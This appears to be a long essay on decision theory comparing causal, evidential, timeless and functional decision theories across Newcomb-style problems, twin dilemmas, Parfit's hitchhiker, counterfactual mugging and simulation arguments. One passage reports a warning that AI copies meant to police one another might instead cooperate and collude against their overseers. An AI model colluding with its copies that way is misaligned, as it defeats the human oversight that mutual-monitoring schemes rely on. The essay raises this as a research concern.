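Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are perfect psychological twins and the prizes come from Newcomb's problem. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Lewis had shown that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin's move in place of the prediction. But the twin version has no predictor, so a defector who gets $1,000 can't complain that a predictor rewards irrationality. She can still say that, given what her twin did, cooperating would have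 left her with nothing.

### An opponent that reads the agent

Salamon's opponent in *Decision theory* is an imaginary AI called Clippy. An agent that intervenes on its innards cooperates with Clippy if having cooperative innards would physically cause Clippy to cooperate, and otherwise defects. Suppose that Clippy scans the agent's circuitry and then makes the same move as the agent with probability s:

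E[U | do(Π = cooperate)] = 5s

E[U | do(Π = defect)] = 1 × s + 6 × (1 − s) = 6 − 5s

Cooperating is better when s is greater than 0.6. With a scan that is 99% reliable, it is worth 4.95 and defecting 1.05.

The match has to come from the scan. Suppose instead that the opponent makes the same move 99% of the time because the same factory built both machines to one design. If Π is the agent's own circuitry, setting it doesn't change the other machine's circuitry, so Δ is zero again. The agent defects even though it expects the opponent to make the same move.

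### An opponent that runs the same algorithm

An agent that intervenes on L doesn't need a scan. Let q be the probability that the opponent runs the same algorithm on the same problem. If it doesn't, suppose that its move is independent of the agent's and that it cooperates with probability c. Then:

E[U | do(L = cooperate)] = 5q + 5c × (1 − q)

E[U | do(L = defect)] = q + (5c + 1) × (1 − q)

Cooperating gains 4 if the opponent runs the same algorithm and loses 1 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1, so the agent cooperates when q is greater than 0.2, whatever c is. Salamon says only that the agent must think a shared algorithm "sufficiently likely".

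The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.2 describe the same amount of dependence. An opponent that runs the agent's algorithm 20% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin makes the same move as the agent 60% of the time. The agents that set Π and L therefore need equally strong links, but they differ in which links they take into account.

The commenter who supplied the payoffs used them to criticise TDT. A TDT program assigns equal probability to meeting another TDT program or a CDT program, so q is 0.5. CDT programs always defect, so the TDT program's expected payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and it cooperates. Someone choosing a program to enter against a field of TDT programs should therefore enter a CDT program, which gets 6, instead of another TDT program, which gets 5.

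Yudkowsky replied that TDT was meant for problems in which the other party responds only to the agent's decision. Here the TDT programs also respond to how the entrant's decision depends on theirs. He suggested that the TDT programs might defect whenever someone enters a CDT program, which would remove the incentive to enter one, but he considered it an unsolved question who "acts first" in such a contest. So the agent can use the threshold to decide what to do for a given q, but not when other people choose their programs in response to its rule.

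q is also hard to determine for a real opponent. Soares argues in *Notes on can you control the past* that the two players need to share only the part of the mind that solves the dilemma. Two strangers may work through a simple game in the same way even if they have nothing else in common, while two complete copies of a person would also draw the same picture on a whiteboard. Needing to share only this part makes a shared algorithm more likely, but perhaps not by much among people. One of Salamon's commenters thought that most people who had studied the dilemma at college had learned to defect, and that those who cooperate by instinct are following a code of honour, which is a different algorithm.

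The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised the general difficulty in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how one could estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes a candidate gets when one person decides to vote for them. Abram Demski, a researcher at the institute, answered that he would look at how strongly the voters' decisions correlate and how much that correlation changes if one ignores some of what one knows.

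This is an evidential answer, and it gives no test for whether two programs count as running the same algorithm. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that without one, FDT reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The formula avoids the problem by treating every opponent as either identical or independent, although most real opponents are neither.

### Two graphs of the twin case

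MacDermott and colleagues give both players identical source code, which removes the uncertainty about q. The agent knows the code will compile into the same policy for both, but it can only find out what that policy does by deciding. They draw two graphs of this situation.

In the physical graph, the source code is a common cause of both players' policies. Each policy has an arrow to that player's move, and both moves have arrows to U. Intervening on Π here means changing the result of compiling the agent's own copy of the code. This cuts the arrow from the source code to Π and leaves the twin's policy unchanged. As under action surgery, the value of cooperating is 5c and the value of defecting is 5c + 1, so the agent defects.

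In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy, Π, to the twin's policy. Intervening on Π means changing how the source code compiles wherever it is compiled. This also changes the twin's policy, so cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 1.

MacDermott and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a causal model must specify how to intervene on and measure each variable. In Newcomb's problem, this is usually obvious from the description. But in the twin case, "change the agent's policy" could describe either operation, and each gives a well-defined answer. Pearl had the physical operation in mind.

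An experimenter could carry out the physical operation by replacing one twin's compiled program and leaving the other's unchanged. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the logical operation. This is FDT's open problem of inferring subjunctive dependence.

### Surgery on the shared source code

For twins like these, a physical intervention further upstream gives the same result as the logical one. Both policies are downstream of the source code in the physical graph, so if the agent sets the code before either copy compiles, code that produces cooperation is worth 5 and code that produces defection is worth 1. An experimenter can test this by editing the file, without supposing that a fixed program has a different output.

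Barnett's rule for locating Π leads to the same advice, because the common source code is the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's procedure. The objection that this code is already in the past still applies, as it did to the brain scan.

This approach would cover many copies of AI systems, since developers can duplicate a system's code or model weights. Some proposals for controlling powerful AI systems have several agents police one another, in the hope that mutual defection keeps each of them honest. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents that cooperate with their copies might instead collude against the people overseeing them.

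However, shared source code can't explain every match. Two agents built by different species might run the same algorithm without any common design, like the human and alien calculators. In that case, editing one agent's source code doesn't change the other's.

Looking for a common cause much further back, perhaps in the early universe, doesn't settle what the second agent would have done if the first had cooperated. The early universe could have differed in many ways that led the first agent to cooperate, and in some of them the second would still have defected. Physical surgery gives no reason to prefer the histories in which both agents' actions change.

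The two kinds of surgery can therefore lead to different choices against the same opponent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the opponent came from the agent's source code and a separate 15% chance that its designers arrived at the same algorithm independently. Otherwise, its move is independent of the agent's. Surgery on the source code gives Δ = 0.10, so cooperating is worse than defecting by 0.5. Surgery on L gives Δ = 0.25, so cooperating is better by 0.25.

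If the opponent's move is certain to match the agent's, the choices are:

| Why the moves match | Set A | Set own circuitry | Set source code | Set L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent scans the agent | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Both come from one source code | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Same algorithm, independent origins | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

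The bottom row is the only one in which L does something that no physical variable can do.

### Controlling a copy or learning about it

*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defends a version of the claim that an agent with an exact copy controls what the copy does. On this view, if the agent wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard light-years away, it only has to write them on its own whiteboard.

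Soares agrees that one should cooperate but rejects this description. He thinks neither player controls the other, because a shared algorithm determines what both do. He imagines asking two people to draw something that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the drawings match. Their drawings would probably differ, even if the two people always made the same choice in simple games, because the drawings depend on personal details they don't share. If one person controlled the other, that person could also make the drawings match. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, likewise prefers to think of the agent as the algorithm that acts through its instances.

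Others say that the agent merely learns what its copy will do. *Decisions are not about changing the world* finds only two possible worlds in the twin dilemma, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. The agent finds out which one it lives in by deciding. Calling this learning doesn't settle what the agent should do, because a causal decision theorist can agree that the agent only learns about its twin and still defect. She thinks a choice should depend on what it causes, not what it reveals.

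Soares's main argument is that the defector goes wrong by including "I defect while my twin cooperates" among the possibilities. Once we remove the two outcomes in which the players differ, cooperating is better. This argument applies Yudkowsky's rule never to imagine the same computation giving different results, and it doesn't depend on the word "control".

The defector can answer, following Joyce, that she doesn't predict a mismatch and uses it only to compare her options. But her comparison relies on an outcome she knew from the start she couldn't get. Because the copy is exact, there isn't even a small chance of error that might make that outcome relevant.

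### A third variable or a second kind of causation

Salamon presents L as a third variable to set, alongside the act and the innards. MacDermott and colleagues keep the agent's policy as the variable to set and change what the arrows mean. On their account, FDT differs from CDT by choosing a decision rule instead of an act and by using logical instead of physical causation. Only the second difference changes the outcome in the twin case, because choosing a policy in the physical graph still leads to defection.

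Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers in the 2021 conversation, describes the difference as whether the agent thinks "I am a physical object" or "I am an algorithm". He treats this as separate from the choice between causal and evidential reasoning and from whether to update on observations, so the three choices give eight combinations. Carlsmith asked whether an agent that evaluates policies but thinks of itself as a physical object differs from one that thinks of itself as an algorithm. The twin case shows that it does, at least if the policy is the agent's own circuitry.

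MacDermott and colleagues treat Garrabrant's distinction as part of the choice between evidential, causal and functional theories. They argue that the distinction makes no difference to an evidential agent, because evidence about what it decides here is also evidence about what similar agents decide, and vice versa. In the twin case, conditioning on cooperation gives 5 and conditioning on defection gives 1 on either graph. The distinction matters only to an agent that performs surgery on the graph, because that agent has to specify what else changes.

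For such an agent, we can draw arrows from L to both players' policies, or leave L out and draw an arrow from one policy to the other, representing a second kind of causation. Both graphs can lead to the same calculation. One of Salamon's commenters preferred to do without the abstract computation, since we can say that two plants are alike without supposing that both are copies of an ideal plant. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they say they posit a logical object only to simplify the exposition and take no position on whether such objects exist. With either graph, we still have to specify which programs change together.

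The claim that an agent should identify with its algorithm is more controversial. Demski said in the conversation that basically everyone who had thought about it much agreed that you control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you. DiGiovanni quotes this remark and says Demski's confidence puzzles him. He asks for a clear argument beyond the intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy.

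Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed functional decision theory (FDT), judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Twins who both cooperate get 5 and twins who both defect get 1, but this comparison changes both players together. The defector refuses to do that when she evaluates her own options, so it doesn't settle the disagreement with her. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) quotes a similar complaint, that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT".

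The intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy is also weaker evidence for L than it first appears. Most copies that anyone could build would share source code or another physical design, and surgery on that design already recommends cooperation. To support L in particular, one would need an equally strong intuition about cooperating with a stranger whose algorithm is the same by coincidence. An agent would seldom have good reason to think it had met such a stranger.

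## Observations made before the choice

In every problem so far, the agent saw nothing informative before it chose. When it does see something informative, the point of intervention alone no longer determines what it will do, because it must also decide whether to hold that observation fixed.

The transparent Newcomb problem shows this most simply. Both boxes are see-through, and in the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box on seeing it full. A policy now needs an entry for each of the two things the agent might see, so there are four policies. Suppose the agent sets Π and ignores what is in front of it. If its entry for a full box is "one box", the box is full 99% of the time, and otherwise it is full 1% of the time:

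| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | 99% | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 1% | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind only when the million is there. It is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues give the same totals, although their footnote for the second total has $1,000,000 where it should have $1,001,000.

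Now suppose the agent sees that the box is full and conditions on this:

E[U | do(Π = one box if full), box full] = $1,000,000

E[U | do(Π = always both boxes), box full] = $1,001,000

The agent still intervenes on its policy, but now it takes both boxes. A full box was very unlikely under the second policy, but conditioning on the observation discards that fact. Replacing Π with L gives the same two figures.

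An agent that intervenes on its act still two-boxes if it ignores the observation. Its probability p that the box is full is then the same for both acts, so two-boxing is $1,000 better. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent one-boxes here by surgery only if it both sets its policy and declines to condition on what it has seen. They call this combination updatelessness, after Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.

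Those who favor one-boxing on seeing a full box argue from commitments. Before the prediction, an agent that uses causal or evidential decision theory would choose to bind itself to one-box if it sees a full box, since this raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act has the same expected winnings without having to bind itself. Two-boxers usually reply that a commitment made after the prediction comes too late. This reply is more persuasive here than in the original problem, because the agent can see the million and knows that taking the other $1,000 will not make it vanish.

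### Why the prediction must depend on the policy

Some versions of the problem specify only that the predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent will one-box. An agent can then falsify every prediction by taking both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about such an agent.

The graph also breaks down if the prediction must match the act. The agent sees the box, so an arrow runs from P to A, and the matching requirement adds an arrow from A to P. The two form a cycle, which a causal Bayes net cannot contain. Reading the arrows as mere associations doesn't help, because the contrary agent also falsifies the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent one-boxes.

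The philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with this by forbidding contrary policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the prediction depend on Π. Arrows then run from Π to P, from P to A and from Π to A, without a cycle. The predictor only has to get the policy's entry for a full box right, and this entry exists whether or not the agent ever sees one. The contrary agent no longer causes a problem. Its entry for a full box is "both boxes", so it usually finds the second box empty and takes only that one. Its policy is the worst of the four and appears in the bottom row of the table.

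### Parfit's hitchhiker

A similar problem, which comes from Derek Parfit, has no boxes. An agent is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take it to the city only if he expects it to pay him $100 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the payment, and the agent cares only about itself. Suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 and that the driver is right 99% of the time. Then the two policies are worth:

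Pay on arrival: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $100) = $989,901

Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Once the agent is in the city, however, its survival is certain, so if it conditions on having arrived, refusing to pay leaves it $100 better off. Agents that use causal or evidential decision theory therefore refuse, and a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert.

Yudkowsky explains in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* why a TDT agent pays. Such an agent recomputes everything downstream of L, including things it already knows, such as its ride to the city. So even after it arrives, it calculates that the driver would have left it behind if its computation had output "refuse". It reaches this answer without having made a promise or earlier commitment, and it would pay even if it hadn't known the driver was judging it.

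Pearl's procedure for strict counterfactuals, such as the one about the cloudy Wednesday, also lets observed effects change, whereas an agent that performs the surgery before conditioning on its observations holds those effects fixed.

Barnett counts paying as a virtue, because an agent that will pay can give the driver an assurance he has reason to believe. The agent's life also goes best if it gives that assurance and keeps it. A defender of CDT can still hold that handing over the $100 in the city is a mistake, but the agent is alive because the driver had reason to believe it would pay.

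### Counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker case, the agent that pays has already received the benefit of being disposed to pay. Vladimir Nesov devised counterfactual mugging, a problem in which the agent that pays never receives that benefit. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the $100.

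If we treat the predictor as perfect, the policies have these values before the toss:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

After the agent conditions on tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Recomputing what lies downstream of L does not change this second comparison, because the coin is not downstream of L and would have landed tails whatever the agent's computation had output. By the rule Yudkowsky states, a TDT agent therefore keeps the coin fixed and refuses.

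An updateless agent pays. Yudkowsky calls Nesov and Dai's theory "even stranger" than his own. As he understands it, the agent never changes the weights it gives to the possible universes. It uses its observations only to pick out the instances of its computation that received the same inputs. These may include instances in universes that the agent could rule out by arithmetic, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3. So the agent might pay even if the predictor had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

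There are thus three ways to treat an observation, and an agent that sets L gets different results from each:

| What the agent holds fixed | Transparent boxes, second one full | Hitchhiker, in the city | Mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it has seen | Both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only what is not downstream of L | One box | Pay | Refuse |
| Nothing it has seen | One box | Pay | Pay |

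### Reasons for not conditioning

Barnett considers a version of the mugging in which the agent pays $5 on tails and may receive $1,000,000 on heads, so a policy of paying is worth $499,997.50 in advance. The coin is tossed after the policy is in place but before the act, so policy surgery alone leaves the modeller to choose between fixing the coin at tails and treating it as random. Barnett proposes a general rule that the agent should not condition on anything it observes between Π and A. The agent still uses the observation to find out which entry of its chosen policy to carry out.

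One worry is that a swindler could toss a coin until it lands tails and then ask for the money. Barnett replies that this is a different decision problem, in which a policy of paying never earns anything, so the agent refuses. The reply is correct, but it makes the agent's choice depend on what the other party would have done after heads. An agent that has only seen tails may have little evidence about that.

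It also seems irrational to give up money for the sake of a world the agent knows is not actual. Barnett accepts this and admits having no compelling argument for paying in this case. The argument rests instead on the hitchhiker case, where ignoring one's observations makes the difference between rescue and death. But a TDT agent also gets the ride, and it would hold the coin fixed in the mugging. The hitchhiker case therefore supports recomputing the effects of one's own policy, a weaker rule than Barnett needs.

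Barnett's rule also depends on when the coin was tossed. If the coin landed before the agent's source code was written, the toss came before Π, and the rule no longer requires the agent to ignore the result. Yet the agent's policy has no influence on the coin in either case, so it is hard to see why the timing should matter.

Meacham thinks it regrettable if a decision theory leads an agent to act differently from how it would have bound itself to act if given the chance earlier. As Barnett reports it, Meacham's theory avoids this by having the agent choose one strategy covering every decision problem it could face. The agent evaluates each strategy using the probabilities it should have had before it had any evidence. Others hold that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves.

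Barnett objects that such probabilities are hard to specify without being arbitrary, and that Meacham says little about why they should guide a choice. Barnett also argues, borrowing from the philosopher Preston Greene, that the one-boxer in Newcomb's problem and the cooperator in the twin dilemma reason from an earlier point in time without having to discard any evidence. That is true, because the agent in those problems has seen nothing it would have to forget. In the mugging, though, the agent that pays has to set aside its knowledge of how the coin landed, so Barnett also has to explain why an agent should reason without evidence it has.

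### One output or the whole mapping

An agent that ignores its observations when valuing its options must still choose whether to set its output for one observation or its whole policy. The FDT formula sets only the output for x, the observation the agent has made. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as setting the whole policy, but they warn that how much of the policy to set is a separate question from whether to update.

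In the transparent Newcomb problem, the two methods agree about a full box. An agent that sees a full box sets only its entry for "full", and one-boxing beats two-boxing by $979,010 or $979,990, depending on the agent's entry for an empty box.

Dai gave an example in which they disagree. Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

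Copy 1 sets the output for the input "1" but not for the input "2". If Copy 1 thinks the other output is equally likely to be A or B, each of its options is worth $5. Copy 2 is in the same position. If both copies break ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing.

Suppose each copy instead sets the whole mapping from numbers to letters. There are four mappings, and the two that assign different letters to 1 and 2 are worth $10 to each copy. Both copies go through the mappings in the same order, so they settle on the same one of these two, say "A for 1, B for 2". Each then picks the letter for its own number, and both get $10. The copies must choose the mapping as if they had not yet read their numbers, then use the numbers to carry it out.

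In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined a related question for agents that act and observe repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state of the world may influence both what the agent does and what it sees. They found two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to such agents. The agent can condition on its next action or on its whole future policy.

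In one example, a parasite makes people ill and fond of cats. The agent may meet a kitten later, but first it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Neither version of the agent would pet the kitten, since petting is evidence of infection. The version that conditions on its policy immediately counts this as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The version that conditions on its next action draws no conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. Here, taking the whole policy into account leads the agent to neglect its health because of how it would treat a kitten it may never meet, so doing so isn't an improvement in itself.

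Causal decision theory has only one extension, because Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the future policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action. They define an intervention on the policy as interventions on each remaining action in sequence, given everything that has happened so far. Such an intervention leaves an earlier prediction unchanged, as policy interventions in reinforcement learning do, so the result doesn't conflict with the values that surgery on Π gives in Newcomb's problem.

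The agent can also look inside the opaque box before choosing. The causal agent is indifferent, since it will take both boxes anyway. The two evidential agents refuse to look, even for free, because they know they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents.

An updateless agent has no such reason to avoid looking. Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that FDT agents never assign negative value to information. If the predictor fills the box by the same rule as in the transparent problem, looking is worth $10 to the agent, because an agent that finds the box empty can still take the $1,000. The $10 is the difference in value between the first two policies in the earlier table.

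### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by their notion of dependence (evidential, physical or logical) and by whether the agent updates. An "updateful" agent selects an act and conditions on what it has seen. For causal decision theory, the updateful version computes E[U | do(A = a), observations] and the updateless version E[U | do(Π = π)]. The combinations give six theories:

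| Theory | Dependence | Updates? | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Evidential | Yes | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Physical | Yes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Logical | Yes | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Evidential | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Physical | No | One box | One box | Defect |
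| FDT | Logical | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With the transparent boxes, behaviour depends only on whether the agent updates on what it sees. In the twin dilemma, the twins see nothing before they move, so behaviour depends only on which notion of dependence the agent uses. The table has no row for TDT, which would match FDT in all three problems. Telling them apart would require adding the counterfactual mugging.

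Updateless EDT also matches FDT in all three. It needs no logical graph, only observed correlations that cover policies as well as acts. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only on problems like the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are badly defined.

A blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein shows how much an evidential agent can gain by not updating. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. If either there is a scandal or the agent would pay, but not both, he sends the agent a message asking for $100 million. The message explains all this.

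Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An agent that conditions on its act therefore pays, though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, the expected losses are very different:

Policy of paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

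Policy of refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Updateless EDT compares these figures and refuses. An ordinary causal agent also refuses, because the scandal is not downstream of its payment.

But an agent that intervenes on its policy Π instead of its action A, and still conditions on the message, pays and so loses $100 million that a causal decision theorist would keep. Given the message, a policy of paying implies that there is no scandal, and a policy of refusing implies that there is one. This appears to be a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observations gets different results by selecting its policy instead of its act, which MacDermott and colleagues remark is hard to construct.

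### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which the updateless choice looks disastrous. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted the agent would take the right one. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent reads in a note that she predicted "right". The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

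To apply FDT, we have to say what the simulated agent saw. Suppose that it saw the same bomb and the same note. Let V be the amount in dollars that the agent would give up to avoid burning. Then the expected losses, without conditioning on the bomb, are:

Take left even when there is a bomb: V ÷ 10²⁴

Take right when there is a bomb: almost exactly $100

Taking the left box is better unless V is more than $10²⁶, so an FDT agent that values its life at less than that takes the box with the bomb. If it conditioned on the bomb, it would compare a loss of V with a loss of $100 and take the right box. MacAskill considers the FDT choice plainly wrong, because the agent can see that it will burn and could avoid this for $100.

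Defenders of FDT reply that the case focuses on the one outcome in a trillion trillion where the policy does badly. Agents that would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, and they keep their $100. This is a good defence of having the policy, but it is less helpful to an agent that is looking at the bomb, because that agent is already in the rare outcome and gains nothing from the others.

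Another reply is that an agent that sees a bomb might be the simulated one, since the simulated agent saw a bomb too. If it is, taking the left box harms nobody and saves the real agent $100. This helps an agent that sets L, even if it conditions on the bomb, because if its computation outputs "left", nearly every instance that sees a bomb is a simulated one. But the reply works only if the simulation is detailed enough to have the agent's experiences. A predictor who worked from a psychological theory could be just as accurate without giving the agent any reason to think it might be simulated.

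A defender may also accept the result. Everitt and colleagues take this kind of view of decision theory in general, holding that what counts is getting the most utility, even by "making crazy decisions". In Bomb, however, the two sides agree on how much utility each policy yields on average and how much each act yields once the bomb is visible. They disagree about which of these figures an agent should maximise, and the goal of getting the most utility does not resolve that disagreement.

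An agent that gave up full updatelessness for TDT would not pay the mugger $100, but it might still take the box with the bomb. The bomb is downstream of L, unlike the coin in the mugging, which was independent of it. If a TDT agent recomputes the contents of the left box from the predictor's usual accuracy, it concludes that the output "left" would have meant no bomb, and it takes the left box. It could instead reason that if it is about to take the left box, the predictor must have made one of her very rare mistakes, and hold that mistake fixed. It would then pay $100 for the right box and live. Yudkowsky's rule for recomputing known consequences does not specify whether to recompute a predictor's error.

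## How the prediction is made and which arrows it justifies

Two predictors can both be right 99% of the time even if one scans the agent's brain and the other has only noticed that people with a certain birthmark tend to take one box. Conditioning on the act gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing in both cases, as long as the agent knows nothing about itself that would reveal the prediction. Surgery can give different answers in the two cases, because the prediction can change only if a path of arrows leads to it from the variable the agent sets.

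A commenter on *Decision theory* described a birthmark-style predictor that looks at a dot on the agent's forehead. So far, everyone with a red dot has had a brain defect that makes them answer "one box!" to every question. Everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain and has taken both boxes. The predictor therefore fills the second box for agents with red dots and leaves it empty for those with blue dots.

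In the graph of this case, the defect influences both the dot and the agent's circuitry, and the prediction depends only on the dot. Setting A, Π or L does not change the colour of the dot. If r is the probability that the dot is red, the expected value of one-boxing is $1,000,000r and that of two-boxing is $1,000 higher, so two-boxing is the better choice under all three surgeries.

An agent that conditions on its act also two-boxes once it knows its dot's colour, because the act then gives no further evidence about the box. Neal (2026) makes this point in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, about a story that some defenders of one-boxing wrote to mock two-boxers. In the story, an oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes and finds the second one empty. She knows that such students nearly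 always take both, so she could have worked out before choosing that the second box was empty, and she was right to take the $1,000.

### Where the being got its rule

Salamon replied to the commenter that an agent that sets its innards might one-box even with the dot. Such an agent asks whether it would have received more money if someone had created it at a particular past moment with a one-boxing policy. The being presumably learned its rule by watching how people with each colour of dot chose. Suppose many of those people were copies of the agent, perhaps with variations, and let Π be the agent's make-up before anyone copied it. If that make-up had led to one-boxing, the copies would have one-boxed too, and the being would have learned to fill the box for blue dots. A path then runs from Π through the copies' choices to the being's rule, and then to the box. As with a brain scan, the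 result depends on placing Π early enough.

According to Salamon, the result of algorithm surgery also depends on how the being chose its rule. The agent may conclude that if agents like it one-boxed, the being would fill the box on seeing a blue dot, or that the being would leave the box empty anyway. The commenter's main point still holds, because a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on anything the agent can set.

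| How the being predicts | Set A | Set Π | Set L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the agent, or builds a simulation from a scan | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Runs the same algorithm, with no physical link to the agent | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Reads the dot, by a rule learned from early copies of the agent | Both boxes | One box, if Π is early enough | One box |
| Reads the dot, by a rule that owes nothing to agents like this one | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

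An agent may not know which row it is in. Suppose that the being runs the agent's algorithm with probability w and otherwise reads the dot, by a rule that owes nothing to similar agents. If it runs the algorithm without error:

E[U | do(L = one box)] = $1,000,000 × [w + (1 − w)r]

E[U | do(L = both boxes)] = $1,000,000 × (1 − w)r + $1,000

One-boxing is ahead by $1,000,000w − $1,000, so the agent one-boxes if w is greater than 0.001. If the being's run of the algorithm is right only 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.00102. The dot's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

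The same calculation works if w is the agent's own uncertainty about the being's method. An agent that is 99% sure the being only looks at dots still expects to gain about $8,800 by one-boxing. With the usual prizes, an agent that sets L therefore rarely needs to know much about the being. If the second box held only $10,000, one-boxing would be better only if w exceeded about 0.1, so the agent would need to know more about the being.

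The being's accuracy is some evidence of its method. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in their religion, diet, reading and perhaps their tendency to take one box or both. A predictor with access to church membership lists or library records might be right 80% of the time there with present-day technology. But some people's choices depend on whether they happen to recall a particular memory or whether their pencil breaks. Neal thinks a predictor could be right about such people 99.99% of the time only by simulating their thoughts in detail. If so, someone who faces a nearly perfect predictor should expect it to run simulations, and this matters even to an agent that intervenes only on its act.

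### When the agent may be the simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study an argument that leads causal decision theorists to one-box without changing what they intervene on. If the being simulates the agent in enough detail, the simulated agent also seems to stand in front of two boxes. An agent in that position can't tell whether it is the real one. If it is the simulation, its act causes the being to fill the box or leave it empty. If it is real, the box is already full or empty, and taking one box only loses $1,000. With equal probabilities for the two possibilities, the advantage of one-boxing is:

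0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

More generally, if the agent thinks it is the simulation with probability s, it one-boxes when s is greater than about 0.001. It still evaluates its options by do(A = a), but it is uncertain which of the two A nodes in the graph is its own, and only the simulation's node has an arrow to the prediction.

Cooper and colleagues distinguish the idea that an agent may be the simulation from theories that set L. An agent that sets L supposes that the prediction and the real act change together, whereas an agent that may be the simulation supposes that it influences only one of them.

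The argument depends on the simulated agent caring how much money the real one gets. If the simulated agent cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to its own interests, since the being will presumably end the simulation soon afterwards. It should then decide as if it were real and take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated agent has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that it isn't the real one. His view is plausible for people, but a designer could build an agent that values only money paid to the machine it runs on, and the argument would not apply to that agent.

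The agent also has to decide how likely it is to be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a being that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. This being is right 75% of the time. The agent makes one choice if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about the probabilities in such cases. Some say that heads keeps its probability of 1/2, so the agent is the simulation with probability 1/4. Others count the expected number of agents in each situation and arrive at 1/3. One-boxing is better by $249,250 on the first view and by about $332,667 on the second, so the dispute doesn't change the agent's decision here, though it could with other prizes.

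An example from Neal shows that the real and simulated agents need not act alike. Suppose the being runs three simulations and predicts the choice that most of them make, and that every instance of the agent can randomise independently. The best policy is to one-box with probability of about 0.99983. The real agent gains an extra $1,000 when it takes both boxes, but loses the million only if at least two of the three simulations do so. The expected gain over always one-boxing is eight cents, which is too little to matter in practice, but it means that the agent does best when its instances sometimes choose differently. A single node for one fixed output would not allow this.

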